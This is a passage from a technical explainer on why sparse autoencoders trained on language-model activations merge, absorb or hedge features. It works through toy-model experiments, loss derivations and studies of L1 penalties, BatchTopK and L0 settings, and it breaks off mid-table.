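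The point at which the two arrangements cost the same follows from the averages. If a share q of the inputs contains a single feature and strengths are independent, then

```
clean latents:     1.00 − 0.50 q
diagonal latents:  0.94 − 0.24 q
```

These are equal at q = 0.22, using unrounded values, so the penalty favours the true features once more than about 22% of inputs contain a single feature. With equal strengths, the diagonal penalty stays at 0.71 regardless of that share, and the break-even point rises to about 59%. The two shares the researchers tried with independent strengths, 50% and 75%, are both well above 22%.

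It is less clear why training missed the better solution. At 75%, the loss falls continuously as the four latents turn together from the diagonals to the compass directions, so no barrier separates the two. But the first 5 degrees of rotation lower the loss by less than 0.2%, and some runs may have stalled there. Others may have settled in lopsided arrangements that the calculation doesn't cover.

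The result for independent strengths also depends heavily on the space being two-dimensional. When red is stronger than circle, the "red triangle" latent can supply the missing red because triangle and circle point in opposite directions, so its triangle part cancels the surplus circle. If all four features were perpendicular, in four dimensions, nothing would cancel the triangle, and four composite latents could not reconstruct a pair with unequal strengths. The autoencoder would also need clean latents, as in the arrangement Till described. With equal strengths, composites would still work in four dimensions.

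Anders and colleagues also pointed out that their model is special in having as many pairs as features. Two sets of two make four features and four pairs, so an autoencoder with four latents can have one for each feature or one for each pair. Two sets of ten would make twenty features and a hundred pairs, and each pair would be much rarer than its members. They expected autoencoders to recover the true features as the sets grew, but wondered whether two features that rarely occurred with anything else might still merge.

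### A larger toy model with rarer features

A commenter pointed Anders to an older and much larger experiment. In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at Conjecture, generated 512 features as random directions in 256 dimensions and trained autoencoders on sums of these features, with an L1 penalty. The decoder columns came close to the true features. This worked over almost a tenfold range of the penalty coefficient λ, and with one to eight times as many latents as features. Other researchers later reproduced the result.

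Both toy models have two features per dimension, so crowding doesn't explain the different outcomes. How often the features fire is a better candidate. In the larger model, about 5 of the 512 features were active on each input, so a typical feature fired about 1% of the time, compared with 50% for the paired features. If two typical features were independent, they would co-occur on roughly 1 input in 10,000, a hundredth as often as either fires. In Till's example at λ = 0.1, merging such a pair lowers the loss only if the feature that loses its latent fires about 15 times less often than that, on less than 1 input in 150,000. Few features can have been that rare unless their frequencies fell off steeply, and the researchers thought the frequencies might have varied too little to resemble a language model's.

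The features were not all independent. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge drew the firing probabilities from a correlated distribution and scaled them so that some features were more common than others. They then made a separate random draw for each feature to decide whether it fired. One of the researchers confirmed to a reader that only the probabilities were correlated, so once they are known, seeing one feature fire gives no information about whether another fires.

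Drawing the features in two steps keeps every pair only weakly correlated. Suppose two features' probabilities always rise and fall together and are spread evenly between zero and twice their average. The features would then co-occur only a third more often than independent ones. With average probabilities near 1%, when one fired, the other would almost always be inactive. The researchers noted that they had not explored different levels of correlation.

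Their score would also have made a few merged pairs hard to notice. For each of the 512 true features, they took the highest cosine similarity with any latent, then averaged these values. If one pair of perpendicular features shared a single composite latent and every other feature had a perfect match, the two merged features would score 0.71 each, but the average would still be 0.999.

Composites alongside clean latents would not lower the score, because it counts only the latent closest to each feature. An autoencoder with eight times as many latents as features had 4,096 latents, of which at most 512 could count. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge expected the rest to be dead latents and duplicates, but Till's argument implies that composites should appear in the spare latents of a wide autoencoder. The experiment by Sharkey et al. shows that an L1 autoencoder can find a large set of rare, weakly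 correlated features, but it cannot rule out that the autoencoder also learns combinations of them.

Anders raised the same concern about averages in his reply to the commenter. He asked whether anyone had studied a few features that were very strongly correlated with each other and almost never appeared with others, since these might bring the problem back even in a high-dimensional model. The commenter agreed that this would need new code to set the correlations by hand and check the cosine similarities for those features alone.

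## What happens when one feature never appears without the other?

Merging is much easier for a nested pair such as "starts with S" (the parent) and "short" (the child). No input contains the child's direction by itself, so the child's latent can add the parent's direction to its own without causing any reconstruction error. No other feature loses its latent, unlike in Till's example. The encoder needs only a negative weight on the child's direction to keep the parent's latent off when the child is present.

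### A proof that absorption lowers the loss

Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption reduces the L1 penalty for a nested pair. Let f1 be the parent's direction and f2 the child's. The two are perpendicular and have length one, and both features fire at strength 1. A number δ between 0 and 1 measures how much of the parent the child's latent has absorbed:

| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
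|---|---|---|
| Parent's latent | f1 − δ f2 | f1 |
| Child's latent | f2 | f2 + δ f1 |

At δ = 0 each latent represents a single feature, and at δ = 1 absorption is complete. When the parent appears alone, its latent fires at 1 and the child's latent stays off, so the reconstruction is f1. When both features appear, the parent's latent fires at 1 − δ and the child's at 1. The reconstruction is then (1 − δ) f1 + f2 + δ f1, which equals f1 + f2 for every δ.

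Reconstruction is therefore perfect throughout, and only the penalty changes. If both features appear on a share p11 of inputs and the parent appears alone on a share p10, the average sum of the activations is

```
p11 · (2 − δ)  +  p10
```

This falls steadily as δ rises, so complete absorption gives the lowest loss for any λ above zero. The loss also decreases all the way to that point, which was not guaranteed in Till's three-feature example.

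The proof compares only solutions in this one family, so it does not show that complete absorption is the best solution overall. It also does not fix the length of the decoder columns. The child's column has length √(1 + δ²), so part of the reduction in the sparsity penalty comes from rescaling, which a fixed column length would prevent.

The result survives the correction. With columns of length one, the child's latent must fire at √(1 + δ²), and the total activation for each co-occurrence is

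```
1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)
```

This is 2 at δ = 0, 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1. Complete absorption therefore lowers the penalty by 0.586λ per co-occurrence, rather than by the λ that the original formula implies. A composite latent gives the same 29% reduction in Till's example, but here there is no tradeoff.

The assumption that both features fire at strength 1 is stronger than necessary. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) models absorption with strengths that vary, as long as the parent's strength stays in a fixed proportion to the child's. If the parent is always half as strong as the child, a child's latent that adds half as much of the parent's direction as of the child's still reconstructs every pair. The same model requires the parent to sometimes appear without the child. Otherwise, the parent's latent would never fire once absorption was complete.

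Dorrell concludes more generally, from the optimality conditions described earlier, that no latent in an optimal dictionary turns on only while another is active. For a nested pair, two clean latents can meet this condition only if their decoder directions are identical, so clean latents with different directions are never even locally optimal, whatever the angle between them and however their strengths vary. Dorrell assumes an encoder that can always find the best code, but for fixed strengths the family in the proof shows that a one-layer encoder can follow the downhill path.

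In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) prove that hierarchies of concepts produce absorption at partial minima. These are points where changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot lower the loss while the same latents fire on the same features. The theorem applies less directly here because the analysis uses an approximate loss that weights each feature by how often it fires alone. A strictly nested child never fires without its parent, so it has no weight in that approximation.

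### The four-feature experiment

Chanin and colleagues also tested nesting in their toy model, which has four perpendicular features. The autoencoder had learned clean latents in this model when the features were independent. The first feature fired on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each, always at strength 1. The autoencoder trained on 100 million activations with an L1 coefficient of 0.00003.

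For the nested version, the researchers made the second feature fire only when the first was active and changed nothing else, so it still fired on 5% of inputs. This produced absorption between those two features, while the other two kept their clean latents.

In the independent version, the first two features also co-occurred, by chance, on 1.25% of inputs. Nesting raised that to 5%, but also removed the 3.75% of inputs on which the second feature had appeared without the first. Those inputs had penalised any latent that mixed the two.

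Independent features can also merge, but by the earlier argument they need a spare latent for their composite. In *Broken Latents*, a later post by the same group, an autoencoder with eight latents learned four independent features that each fired on 20% of inputs. Each feature had a clean latent, but a fifth latent combined two of the features and fired alone when both were present. Of the other three latents, two were dead and one was a duplicate. Only one of the six possible pairs had merged, although every pair co-occurred on about 4% of inputs.

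The same absorption pattern appeared when features were in superposition. *Toy models of feature absorption in SAEs* repeated the nested experiment with ten features in nine dimensions, so that each feature had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 or −0.1 with every other. The researchers raised the L1 coefficient to 0.03 because they thought the more crowded setting required it. Absorption depends on the encoder and decoder being different, and forcing them to be identical removed it in these toy models. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in a BatchTopK autoencoder, so it does not require an L1 penalty.

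In the main experiment, λ was 0.00003 and the pair appeared on 5% of inputs, so complete absorption lowers the average loss by less than one millionth. This tiny incentive may be enough, because the reconstruction error is the same for every value of δ and no other part of the loss opposes absorption. But with equal reconstruction error, training could also end near the absorbed solution for reasons unrelated to the penalty. A run with λ set to zero would help to separate the two explanations.

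### A parent whose strength varies

Features in a language model are unlikely to fire at exactly the same strength every time. Chanin and colleagues therefore let the parent feature's strength vary around 1 while keeping the child's at 1. A fully absorbing latent could not represent this variation, and the trained autoencoder learned partial absorption.

A single angle describes this arrangement. The following calculation is not in the paper. Suppose the child's decoder column has length one and tilts from the child's direction towards the parent's by an angle θ. No tilt means no absorption, and 45° is complete absorption for features of equal strength. If the child fires at 1 and the parent at a, perfect reconstruction requires

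```
child's latent   =  1 / cos θ
parent's latent  =  a − tan θ     (or 0 if this is negative)
```

The child's latent fired at 1.27, which implies a tilt of 38°. The tangent of 38° is 0.78, so the parent's latent should fire at whatever remains of the parent's strength above 0.78. It did, to two decimal places:

| Parent's strength | Child's latent | Parent's latent, calculated | Parent's latent, observed |
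|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.27 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.90 | 1.27 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.75 | 1.26 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the child's latent adds slightly too much of the parent, and no latent can subtract the surplus. This keeps the tilt below 45°. A larger tilt lowers the penalty on most pairs but creates an error on those where the parent is weak. Tilting causes no error as long as the tangent of the tilt angle stays below the parent's lowest strength.

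For the same reason, the best tilt depends only weakly on λ. If the parent's strength follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, the loss is lowest at about 33° for λ = 0.00003 and about 39° for λ = 0.005, so increasing λ nearly 170-fold adds only about six degrees. The observed 38° is within this range, closer to the value for the larger λ.

The paper describes the 0.1 as a variance, while the October 2024 post describes it as a standard deviation. The post's description fits the results better, because with a variance of 0.1 (a standard deviation of 0.32), the best tilt would be less than 20° at either coefficient.

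Explaining the post's own version of this run, described earlier, requires one more assumption. The child's activation of 1.37 implies an angle of 43° and should leave only 0.06 for the parent's latent, but that latent fired at 0.20. It also fired at 1.14, rather than 1, when the parent appeared alone at strength 1. A learned constant offset of −0.14 along the parent's direction would explain both differences, because the parent's latent would have to fire 0.14 higher to compensate.

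Partial absorption is consistent with Dorrell's rule that no latent turns on only while another is active. The rule requires the parent's latent to be off on at least some of the inputs where the child appears, but not necessarily all of them. Turning it off increases the loss least on the inputs where the parent is weakest. This makes the latent confusing to use as a detector for the parent, because its activation drops from 1 to 0.22 when the child is present, and a further small drop in the parent's strength turns it off completely.

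### A child that sometimes appears alone

Few pairs of concepts are perfectly nested. To see how much this matters, we can add the case that the proof excludes. Suppose the child appears alone on a share p01 of inputs. Its latent then wrongly adds δ of the parent, for a squared error of δ². The parts of the loss that depend on δ are now

```
λ · p11 · (2 − δ)  +  p01 · δ²
```

The loss is lowest at δ = λ · p11 / (2 · p01), or at complete absorption if that value exceeds 1. The sparsity penalty falls in proportion to δ, while the added reconstruction error grows in proportion to δ², so a slight tilt lowers the loss however often the child appears alone. When the features are perfectly nested, p01 is zero and the tilt adds no error.

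Columns of length one give the same result for small tilts, with θ in radians instead of δ. This calculation ignores the autoencoder's constant offset, which can compensate for some of the shrinkage. Including the offset replaces p11/p01 with p11/p01 minus the parent's odds (the ratio of inputs with the parent to inputs without it). The best tilt for independent features is then exactly zero, which agrees with Dorrell's finding that only correlated features mix in this way.

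Chanin and colleagues tested a child feature that fired alongside its parent 95% of the time and alone the other 5%. When both appeared, the child's latent fired at 1.05 and the parent's at 0.67, and when the child appeared alone, its latent fired at 0.95. A tilt of 18° accounts for all three numbers, since it gives 1.05 and 0.68 for the pair and a best activation of cos 18°, or 0.95, for the child alone.

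The size of the tilt is much harder to explain. The child appeared with its parent 19 times as often as without it. At that ratio and the main experiment's coefficient of 0.00003, the formula gives a tilt of about 0.02°, too small to see in any of the activations. According to the paper, its variants use the same setting as the main experiment, and it gives no different coefficient for this one. The October 2024 post gives coefficients for its two versions of the run, but they do not resolve the discrepancy.

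| Run | λ | Pair: child's latent, parent's latent | Child alone | Tilt that fits | Tilt with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 0.00003 (main experiment) | 1.05, 0.67 | 0.95 | 18° | 0.02° |
| Post, weaker penalty | 0.005 | 1.07, 0.61 | 0.93 | 21° | 2.6° |
| Post, stronger penalty | 0.02 | 1.40, 0 | 0.70 | 45° | 9.6° |

The last column comes from the full loss for columns of length one, which for tilts up to 45° is

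```
λ · p11 · (1 − tan θ + 1/cos θ)  +  p01 · (sin² θ + λ cos θ)
```

In every run, the features merged far more than would minimize the loss. In the post's run with the weaker penalty, the tilt increases reconstruction error by about four times as much as it reduces the L1 penalty, so two clean latents would have had a lower loss. With the stronger penalty, complete merging would be optimal only if the child appeared with its parent at least 84 times as often as without it.

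An error in the post's stated coefficients is not a good explanation for the gap between the calculated and observed tilts. Multiplying both coefficients by nine would make the tilts match. But the larger coefficient would then be 0.18, and shrinkage would reduce the composite latent's activation to 1.32, well below the 1.40 that the post reports.

Both runs would also fit if the child had appeared alone in only about one of every 180 occurrences, instead of one in 20. Alternatively, a latent that fires mainly on pairs may first learn the sum of the two features, because most of its inputs contain both. The rare inputs with the child alone would then have to pull the latent's column back, and training may have ended before they did. Without further runs, the mismatch remains unexplained. The experiments show that merging can occur without perfect nesting, but the penalty alone does not account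 for how strongly these features merged.

### Parents with many children

The toy models with four features have one child per parent, but "starts with S" has thousands. Each child can absorb the parent in the same way, and each one that does adds another case where the parent's latent fails to fire. In the four-feature experiment, the single child appeared in a fifth of the parent's occurrences. If every occurrence of a parent included a child that absorbed it, the parent's latent would never fire.

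This works without error as long as the children are mutually exclusive. A token can't be both "short" and "snake", so at most one of the absorbing latents fires at a time. But some children overlap, such as "dog" and "brown animal" under the parent "animal". If both children's latents include a full copy of "animal", a brown dog activates both and the reconstruction contains "animal" twice. Latent activations can't be negative, so the parent's latent can't subtract the extra copy.

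One of the two children can still absorb the parent with no downside. Suppose the latent for "dog" does so. It then already supplies the parent on brown dogs, so for the "brown animal" latent, brown dogs have the same effect as inputs on which a child appears alone. The formula for the best tilt applies again, with brown dogs in place of the child alone and other brown animals in place of the pair. At a small λ, the second child can absorb much of the parent only if brown dogs are rare among brown animals. Nesting therefore favours merging most strongly when a parent's children are mutually exclusive, as they are for the words that begin with a given letter, which Chanin and colleagues chose for their tests on language models.

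## Is the L1 penalty the cause, or any limit on how many latents can be used?

Absorption also occurs in BatchTopK autoencoders, which have no L1 penalty, so the penalty can't be the only cause of merging. TopK autoencoders, which also lack the penalty, keep the k largest activations on each input. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, so an input with many features can use more latents than an input with few, as long as the average is k. Both kinds train almost entirely on reconstruction error. Features might also mix because the autoencoder has fewer latents than there are features, a cause unrelated to sparsity.

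### Absorption under a fixed count

For their BatchTopK experiment, Chanin and colleagues used twelve perpendicular features of strength 1. Ten of them fired independently, each on 15% of inputs. The parent fired on 40%, and the child on 60% of the parent's occurrences, or 24% of inputs. With k = 2, the autoencoder showed clear absorption. (The caption of their plot gives k as 12, probably a slip for the number of features.)

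The choice of k matters because the firing rates add up to an average of 2.14 features per input, so clean latents would need more than the two activations available. With complete absorption, the parent and child never need two latents at once, so the average falls to 1.90, which is within the limit.

A calculation that is not in the paper shows how the count limit favours absorption. With clean latents, the reconstruction omits 0.14 features per input, for a squared error of 0.14. If the child's latent takes over a share δ of the parent, the parent's latent fires at only 1 − δ on the pairs. BatchTopK cuts these activations first because they are the weakest in the batch, so the error is 0.14 × (1 − δ)². The error falls steadily as δ increases, as the L1 penalty did in the proof for nested features, and reaches zero when absorption is complete.

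With k = 3, the clean latents would have fit within the limit, so absorption would have had no advantage. Unlike an L1 penalty, a limit on the number of active latents favors absorption only when the limit is too low for the clean solution.

### Till's rare feature under a fixed count

A tight limit on the number of active latents also strengthens Till's original argument, because it rewards merging for halving that number, while an L1 penalty rewards only the 29% reduction in total activation. Merging also helps more under a tight limit because it lets another latent fire and reconstruct a feature that would otherwise be missing, whereas under an L1 penalty it only lowers the loss by a fraction of λ.

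We can redo the three-feature example on these terms, again with perpendicular features of strength 1 and an encoder that handles the composite perfectly. Call the average number of active features minus k the shortage. Replacing feature 3's latent with a composite of features 1 and 2 then lowers the error whenever

```
shortage  >  p3
```

where p3 is the share of inputs with feature 3. Some features have to go unreconstructed anyway, and if the shortage is larger than p3, feature 3 can be among them at no extra cost. The composite then reconstructs two features for the price of one.

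With a shortage of 0.2, feature 3 could fire on almost 20% of inputs and still lose its latent, even to a pair that co-occurs less often than feature 3 fires. Under an L1 penalty with λ = 0.1, feature 3 had to be about 15 times rarer than the pair to lose its latent. The composite still has the problem with varying strengths described earlier, so these figures are the most favourable case for merging.

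### Correlated features when the count is too low

In *Sparse but Wrong*, first released in August 2025 and later presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) studied what happens when the count doesn't match the data. Their smallest toy model has five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each fires on 40% of inputs, so two are active on average. One feature, f0, is positively correlated with each of the other four, which are not correlated with one another.

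A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five features. The researchers then set L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct solution, to rule out a bad initialization as the cause of any error. Training moved the autoencoder away from that solution. The latents for the four features other than f0 each gained a positive component of f0, but no component of one another's features. When the researchers made the correlations negative, the same four latents gained a negative component of f0.

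One way to understand this is that when the autoencoder can't use the latent for f0, another active latent is still evidence about whether f0 is present. If the correlation is positive, adding a little f0 to that latent's decoder column usually improves the reconstruction. If the correlation is negative, the active latent is evidence that f0 is absent, so it helps to subtract some of the average amount of f0 that the constant offset supplies. Uncorrelated features give no such evidence.

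Negative mixing may be the bigger problem in a language model, because most pairs of specific topics rarely appear together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative component of Harry Potter.

Till's kind of composite did not appear among the four uncorrelated features because none was rare enough to drop. This follows from the inequality above, since the shortage was 0.2 and every feature fired on 40% of inputs.

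The larger toy model has 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and firing rates that fall linearly from 34.5% to 5%. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give its true L0 as 11, although the stated rates add up to about 9.9. An autoencoder with an L0 of 11 learned the true features. With an L0 of 5, every latent was affected, those for common features most.

They then compared this autoencoder with one they had built from the true features and also restricted to an L0 of 5. The trained autoencoder had a lower mean squared error, 2.73 against 4.88, so its wrong latents were not a failure of training. They also prove that when L0 is below its true value, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, so gradient descent moves away from it after any small disturbance.

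This undermines a standard way of comparing autoencoders. Researchers usually plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the design with the lower curve. Below the true L0, they would choose an autoencoder that mixes features over one with perfect latents.

### When the count is too high

Allowing too many active latents can also mix features, but for a different reason than allowing too few. In the same 50-feature model, an autoencoder with an L0 of 18 learned mixed latents, though many of its latents were still correct. When more latents can be active than are needed, the correct dictionary and many mixed ones all reconstruct everything, and nothing in the loss favours the correct one. Till made a similar point about setting λ too low.

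Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the effects of an L0 that is too low are harder to undo than those of one that is too high. They trained autoencoders whose L0 moved gradually to 11 over 25,000 steps and stayed there for another 5,000. The autoencoder that started at 20 ended with the correct features, but the one that started at 2 kept many wrong ones, presumably because a low L0 rewards mixing features and leaves the latents in a local minimum.

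### Looking for the right count in a language model

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect measure. They average the absolute cosine similarity between every pair of decoder columns. This average should be higher when latents share pieces of the same features. In the toy model, it was lowest at the true L0.

However, the measure can miss some merging. In the compass experiment, the four diagonal latents had the same angles between them as the four clean ones, so this average would have been the same for both arrangements. The measure also requires training a series of autoencoders with different L0 values.

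The researchers tried the approach on Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google. Their main evidence there is a related score, based on how strongly input activations project onto the decoder columns. In layer 5, this score rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Sparse probing, which measures how well a simple classifier performs when it may use only a few latents, gave its best results at around the same L0 on a benchmark of more than 100 tasks. In layer 12, the projection score for BatchTopK autoencoders was lowest at an L0 of 200 to 250. Most of the public autoencoders they surveyed had an L0 below 100, which they consider too low.

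This is only suggestive evidence that a low L0 mixes features in Gemma, because there was no known dictionary to compare with. In *A is for Absorption*, an earlier study of the same model, Chanin and colleagues found that the best latents for detecting a word's first letter came from autoencoders with lower L0s, roughly 25 to 50 in the early layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones. Detection of rare letters such as Z was best at the lowest L0 available. The autoencoders and tasks differed, so the results don't directly conflict, but they make it less plausible that a single L0 is correct for all features.

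Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this themselves. Some latents in layer 12 seemed cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed worse, which suggests that the L0 was too low for some latents and too high for others. BatchTopK applies one threshold to all its latents. JumpReLU autoencoders, which learn a separate threshold for each latent, did as badly as BatchTopK at a low L0 but much better at a high one.

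### Too few latents

The autoencoders in these toy models had as many latents as there were features. With fewer latents, some features must go unrepresented, but that alone doesn't cause mixing. *Broken Latents*, the December 2024 post, describes an autoencoder with five latents trained on 20 independent features of different strengths and frequencies. It learned a clean latent for each of the five features that would have added most to the reconstruction error if left out, and didn't represent the rest.

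The result changed when one of the unrepresented features became the parent of two represented ones. Each child's latent then included part of the parent and a negative component of the other child. The negative components probably keep the reconstruction from including too much of the parent when both children fire. In another run, the parent was itself common and strong enough to warrant its own latent. The autoencoder then represented the parent and both children with two latents, which freed a latent for another feature. Till had worried that merging would instead leave a feature without one.

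Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named this kind of mixing in *Feature Hedging* and traced it to the reconstruction error. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) lists their paper as a preprint without peer review, but readers can check the paper's central example by hand. The example has two perpendicular features, f1 and f2, and an autoencoder with a single latent. Feature f1 fires on 25% of inputs in every run, and only its relation to f2 changes.

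| Relation | f2 fires when f1 is on | f2 fires when f1 is off | What the latent learns | Effect of a stronger L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | f1 | (nothing to correct) |
| Nested | 20% | never | f1 plus some f2 | none |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | f1 plus some f2 | removes the mixing |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | f1 minus some f2 | none |

### The nested case without any sparsity penalty

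Suppose the latent's direction has length one and tilts from f1 towards f2 by an angle φ. The encoder and decoder use the same direction, and there are no biases and no penalty. The latent then reconstructs whatever part of the input lies along its direction. When f1 appears alone, the squared error is sin² φ. When both features appear, it is 1 − sin 2φ. The average error is

```
p10 · sin² φ  +  p11 · (1 − sin 2φ)
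```

where p10 is the share of inputs with f1 alone and p11 the share with both. It is lowest at

```
tan 2φ  =  2 · p11 / p10
```

In the nested run, p11 is 0.05 and p10 is 0.2, so the best tilt is about 13°. At that angle, the latent contains 0.24 parts of f2 to one part of f1. Chanin and colleagues found a ratio of about 0.25 in the trained autoencoder, even though it had biases and a weak L1 penalty.

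Tilting lowers the average error from 0.050 to 0.038. The latent reconstructs f1 alone slightly worse but the pairs much better. Sparsity plays no role, because one latent fires on every input with f1 whether it tilts or not.

*Feature Hedging* plots the same kind of loss curve for two other sets of probabilities, with L1 coefficients of 0 and 0.1, and reports that the penalty does not move the minimum. The calculated shift is less than 0.2° for both sets.

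The constant offset explains why independent features don't mix. In that run, the offset contained f2 at a strength of 0.2, which is how often f2 fires. This added the average amount of f2 to every reconstruction, and adding more or less when f1 fired would not have improved the reconstruction on average. Mixing helps only if f1 carries information about f2, so chance co-occurrence is not enough.

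### An L1 penalty that prevents mixing

In the positively correlated run, the latent mixed the features at an L1 coefficient of 0.001 but learned f1 alone at 0.1. Adding some f2 to the encoder makes the latent activate on f2 when f1 is absent, which the L1 penalty discourages. In the nested run, f2 never appears without f1, so mixing causes no extra activations to penalize. With a negative correlation, the encoder subtracts f2, which doesn't make the latent activate more often either.

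So in a narrow autoencoder, the L1 penalty can have the opposite of the effect that Till predicted.

Chanin and colleagues also ran the two correlated cases with a second latent, so that each feature could have its own. Both autoencoders learned the true features. The L1 coefficient in the positively correlated case was only 0.001, for which the earlier formula for small tilts predicts a tilt of about 0.01°, too small to notice. At this coefficient, the mixing in the single latent came almost entirely from having fewer latents than features.

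### Telling absorption from hedging

Adding latents remedies hedging but tends to worsen absorption, so it helps to know which one has affected a given latent. For a nested pair, hedging and absorption affect the latents differently.

| | Parent's latent, encoder | Parent's latent, decoder | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | parent minus child | parent | decoder adds the parent |
| Hedging | parent plus some child | parent plus some child | does not exist |

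Hedging changes the encoder and decoder in the same way, so forcing the two to be identical doesn't prevent hedging, although it did prevent absorption in the earlier toy models. In *Broken Latents*, a single latent trained on a parent feature with two child features learned almost the same mixture with or without this constraint.

A good match between encoder and decoder is therefore not evidence against hedging. *HiPACE* (2026) uses the mismatch between the two as a hedging score. It found a median cosine similarity of 0.94 between encoder and decoder in latents for 50 families of related words in Pythia-160m, a small language model. It concludes that the latents are structurally clean and that hedging does not explain an unexpected result elsewhere in the study. The high similarity makes strong absorption in those latents less likely, but hedged latents would have equally high similarity.

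To look for hedging in Gemma-2-2b, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continued training it, alongside a copy without the extra latents. If an existing latent contains part of a feature that has no latent of its own, giving that feature a latent should remove that part. They then measured how far the old decoder columns had moved along the directions of the new latents, and subtracted the movement along 64 random directions. They measured only decoder columns because absorption leaves the parent's column unchanged.

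The resulting score was much higher in autoencoders with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still above zero at 65,536, the largest width tested. BatchTopK autoencoders scored higher than L1 autoencoders, as would be expected if the L1 penalty suppresses some of the mixing. In one example, a new latent fired on CSS files linked from web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used for such links.

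The trend with width is better evidence than the score staying above zero. Random directions are a lenient comparison, because ordinary changes during training probably follow the same well-used directions as the new latents. The score also ignores sign, so it counts movement both towards and away from a new latent, although hedging on a parent's latent predicts only movement away.

### Widening and narrowing the claim about L1

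The table below compares the three limits, assuming features have fixed strength. "Enough" means that mixing can lower the loss, though training may not always find the mixed solution.

| Limit | What mixing saves | Chance co-occurrence | Correlation | Nesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | total activation, by 0.586λ per pair | enough, if a latent is spare or serves a rare feature | a slight tilt if positive | absorption |
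| Count of active latents, if too low | one activation, which can go to another feature | enough in principle, on similar terms | mixing, positive or negative | absorption |
| Number of latents, if too low | error on features without a latent | not enough | mixing, positive or negative | mixing of child into parent |

Any pressure to use fewer latents at a time, not only an L1 penalty, can reward composite latents and absorption. A tight limit on the number of active latents rewards them more than a typical L1 penalty does, so replacing the L1 penalty with TopK or BatchTopK doesn't remove the incentive unless k is high enough for the clean solution.

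Sparsity pressure doesn't explain every latent that mixes correlated features. Having too few latents can cause mixing without any sparsity pressure, and an L1 penalty sometimes reduces it. Language-model autoencoders are probably affected by both sparsity pressure and a shortage of latents, since even very wide ones seem to miss features. A mixed decoder column is therefore weak evidence for Till's argument by itself. An encoder that suppresses a latent when a related feature is present is better evidence, because hedging, the mixing caused by too few latents, would push the encoder the other way if the features were positively correlated or nested.

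## Do larger toy models end up in the merged solution?

The arithmetic above shows when merging lowers the loss, but training may not reach the solution with the lowest loss. Anders and colleagues found composites at settings where clean latents would have had a lower loss, whereas the four-feature model with a nested pair reached the absorbed solution. Both experiments used only a handful of latents. Three studies from 2026 trained autoencoders on hundreds or thousands of known features, and many of these autoencoders failed to find the true features even when no features were nested or correlated.

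### The best dictionary for one nested pair

Chanin and colleagues' proof about absorption compared only solutions within one family. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports a broader result by Lionel Levine from MAIS, a 2026 research agenda on superposition. Levine proved that for two nested features, the best of all possible dictionaries shows complete absorption, with one latent on the parent's direction and one on the sum of parent and child, scaled to length one. Like Dorrell's results, the proof assumes exact coding, in which the encoder always finds the best code.

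For features of fixed strength, this follows from the earlier result about rays. A nested pair produces only two kinds of non-zero input, the parent alone and the parent with its child, and each kind lies on one ray. Two latents can cover one ray each, and no other arrangement has a lower L1 penalty. Two independent features produce three rays, too many for two latents to cover one each. With hundreds of features and several active at once, almost every input has its own ray, so Levine's result doesn't determine the best dictionary.

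Even if we knew the best dictionary, training might not find it. Dorrell shows that in a wide enough dictionary, every local minimum of the loss is also a global minimum. But the proof requires about N²/2 latents for N data points, or about 34 billion latents for the 262,144 data points in Plascencia's experiment, so the guarantee doesn't apply at any practical width.

Dorrell also checked whether real autoencoders meet the optimality conditions. They met them on their own training data and failed increasingly on more distant datasets. We would expect this near a local minimum, but a solution can meet the conditions without being a local minimum, and meeting them does not rule out a better solution.

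### 256 features in 64 dimensions

Levine's agenda also includes an experiment to map the conditions under which training recovers the true features or merges them, and Plascencia ran part of it. The toy model has 256 features with random directions in 64 dimensions, grouped into 128 possible parent-child pairs. A nesting fraction between 0 and 1 sets how many of these pairs are nested.

Most features fire independently on 1 input in 32, at a random strength between 1 and 2. A nested child fires only if its own random draw and its parent's both succeed, so it fires on 1 input in 1,024. The average input therefore has eight active features without nesting and about four when every pair is nested.

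The autoencoders had a standard ReLU encoder, an L1 penalty and 128, 256 or 512 latents. Plascencia used five values of λ from 0.0001 to 0.01. These correspond to 0.0002 to 0.02 in the loss given earlier, because Plascencia's version halves the squared error. The possible outcomes had strict definitions:

- **Recovery:** each of the 256 features has its own latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95.
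- **Merge:** a latent lies within a distance of 0.05 of a mixture of two features, with at least 0.1 of each, and has a cosine of at most 0.9 with either.
- **Split:** at least two latents have a cosine of 0.95 or more with the same feature. These are near-duplicates, not the more specific latents that "feature splitting" usually refers to.

The full plan has 165 combinations of nesting, λ and width, each with 20 random starts. Under the prescribed training method, which uses all 262,144 samples at every step, Plascencia completed ten combinations, or 200 runs. None recovered all the features or contained a merge. The table shows averages for six of the ten combinations. The last column gives the number of active latents, converted from Plascencia's densities.

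| Nesting fraction | λ | Latents | Median best cosine per feature | Features with a latent at 0.90 or above | Active latents (active features) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 256 | 0.58 | 0 | 123 (8) |
| 0.5 | 0.0001 | 256 | 0.47 | 2 | 80 (6) |
| 0.5 | 0.003 | 256 | 0.73 | 23 | 115 (6) |
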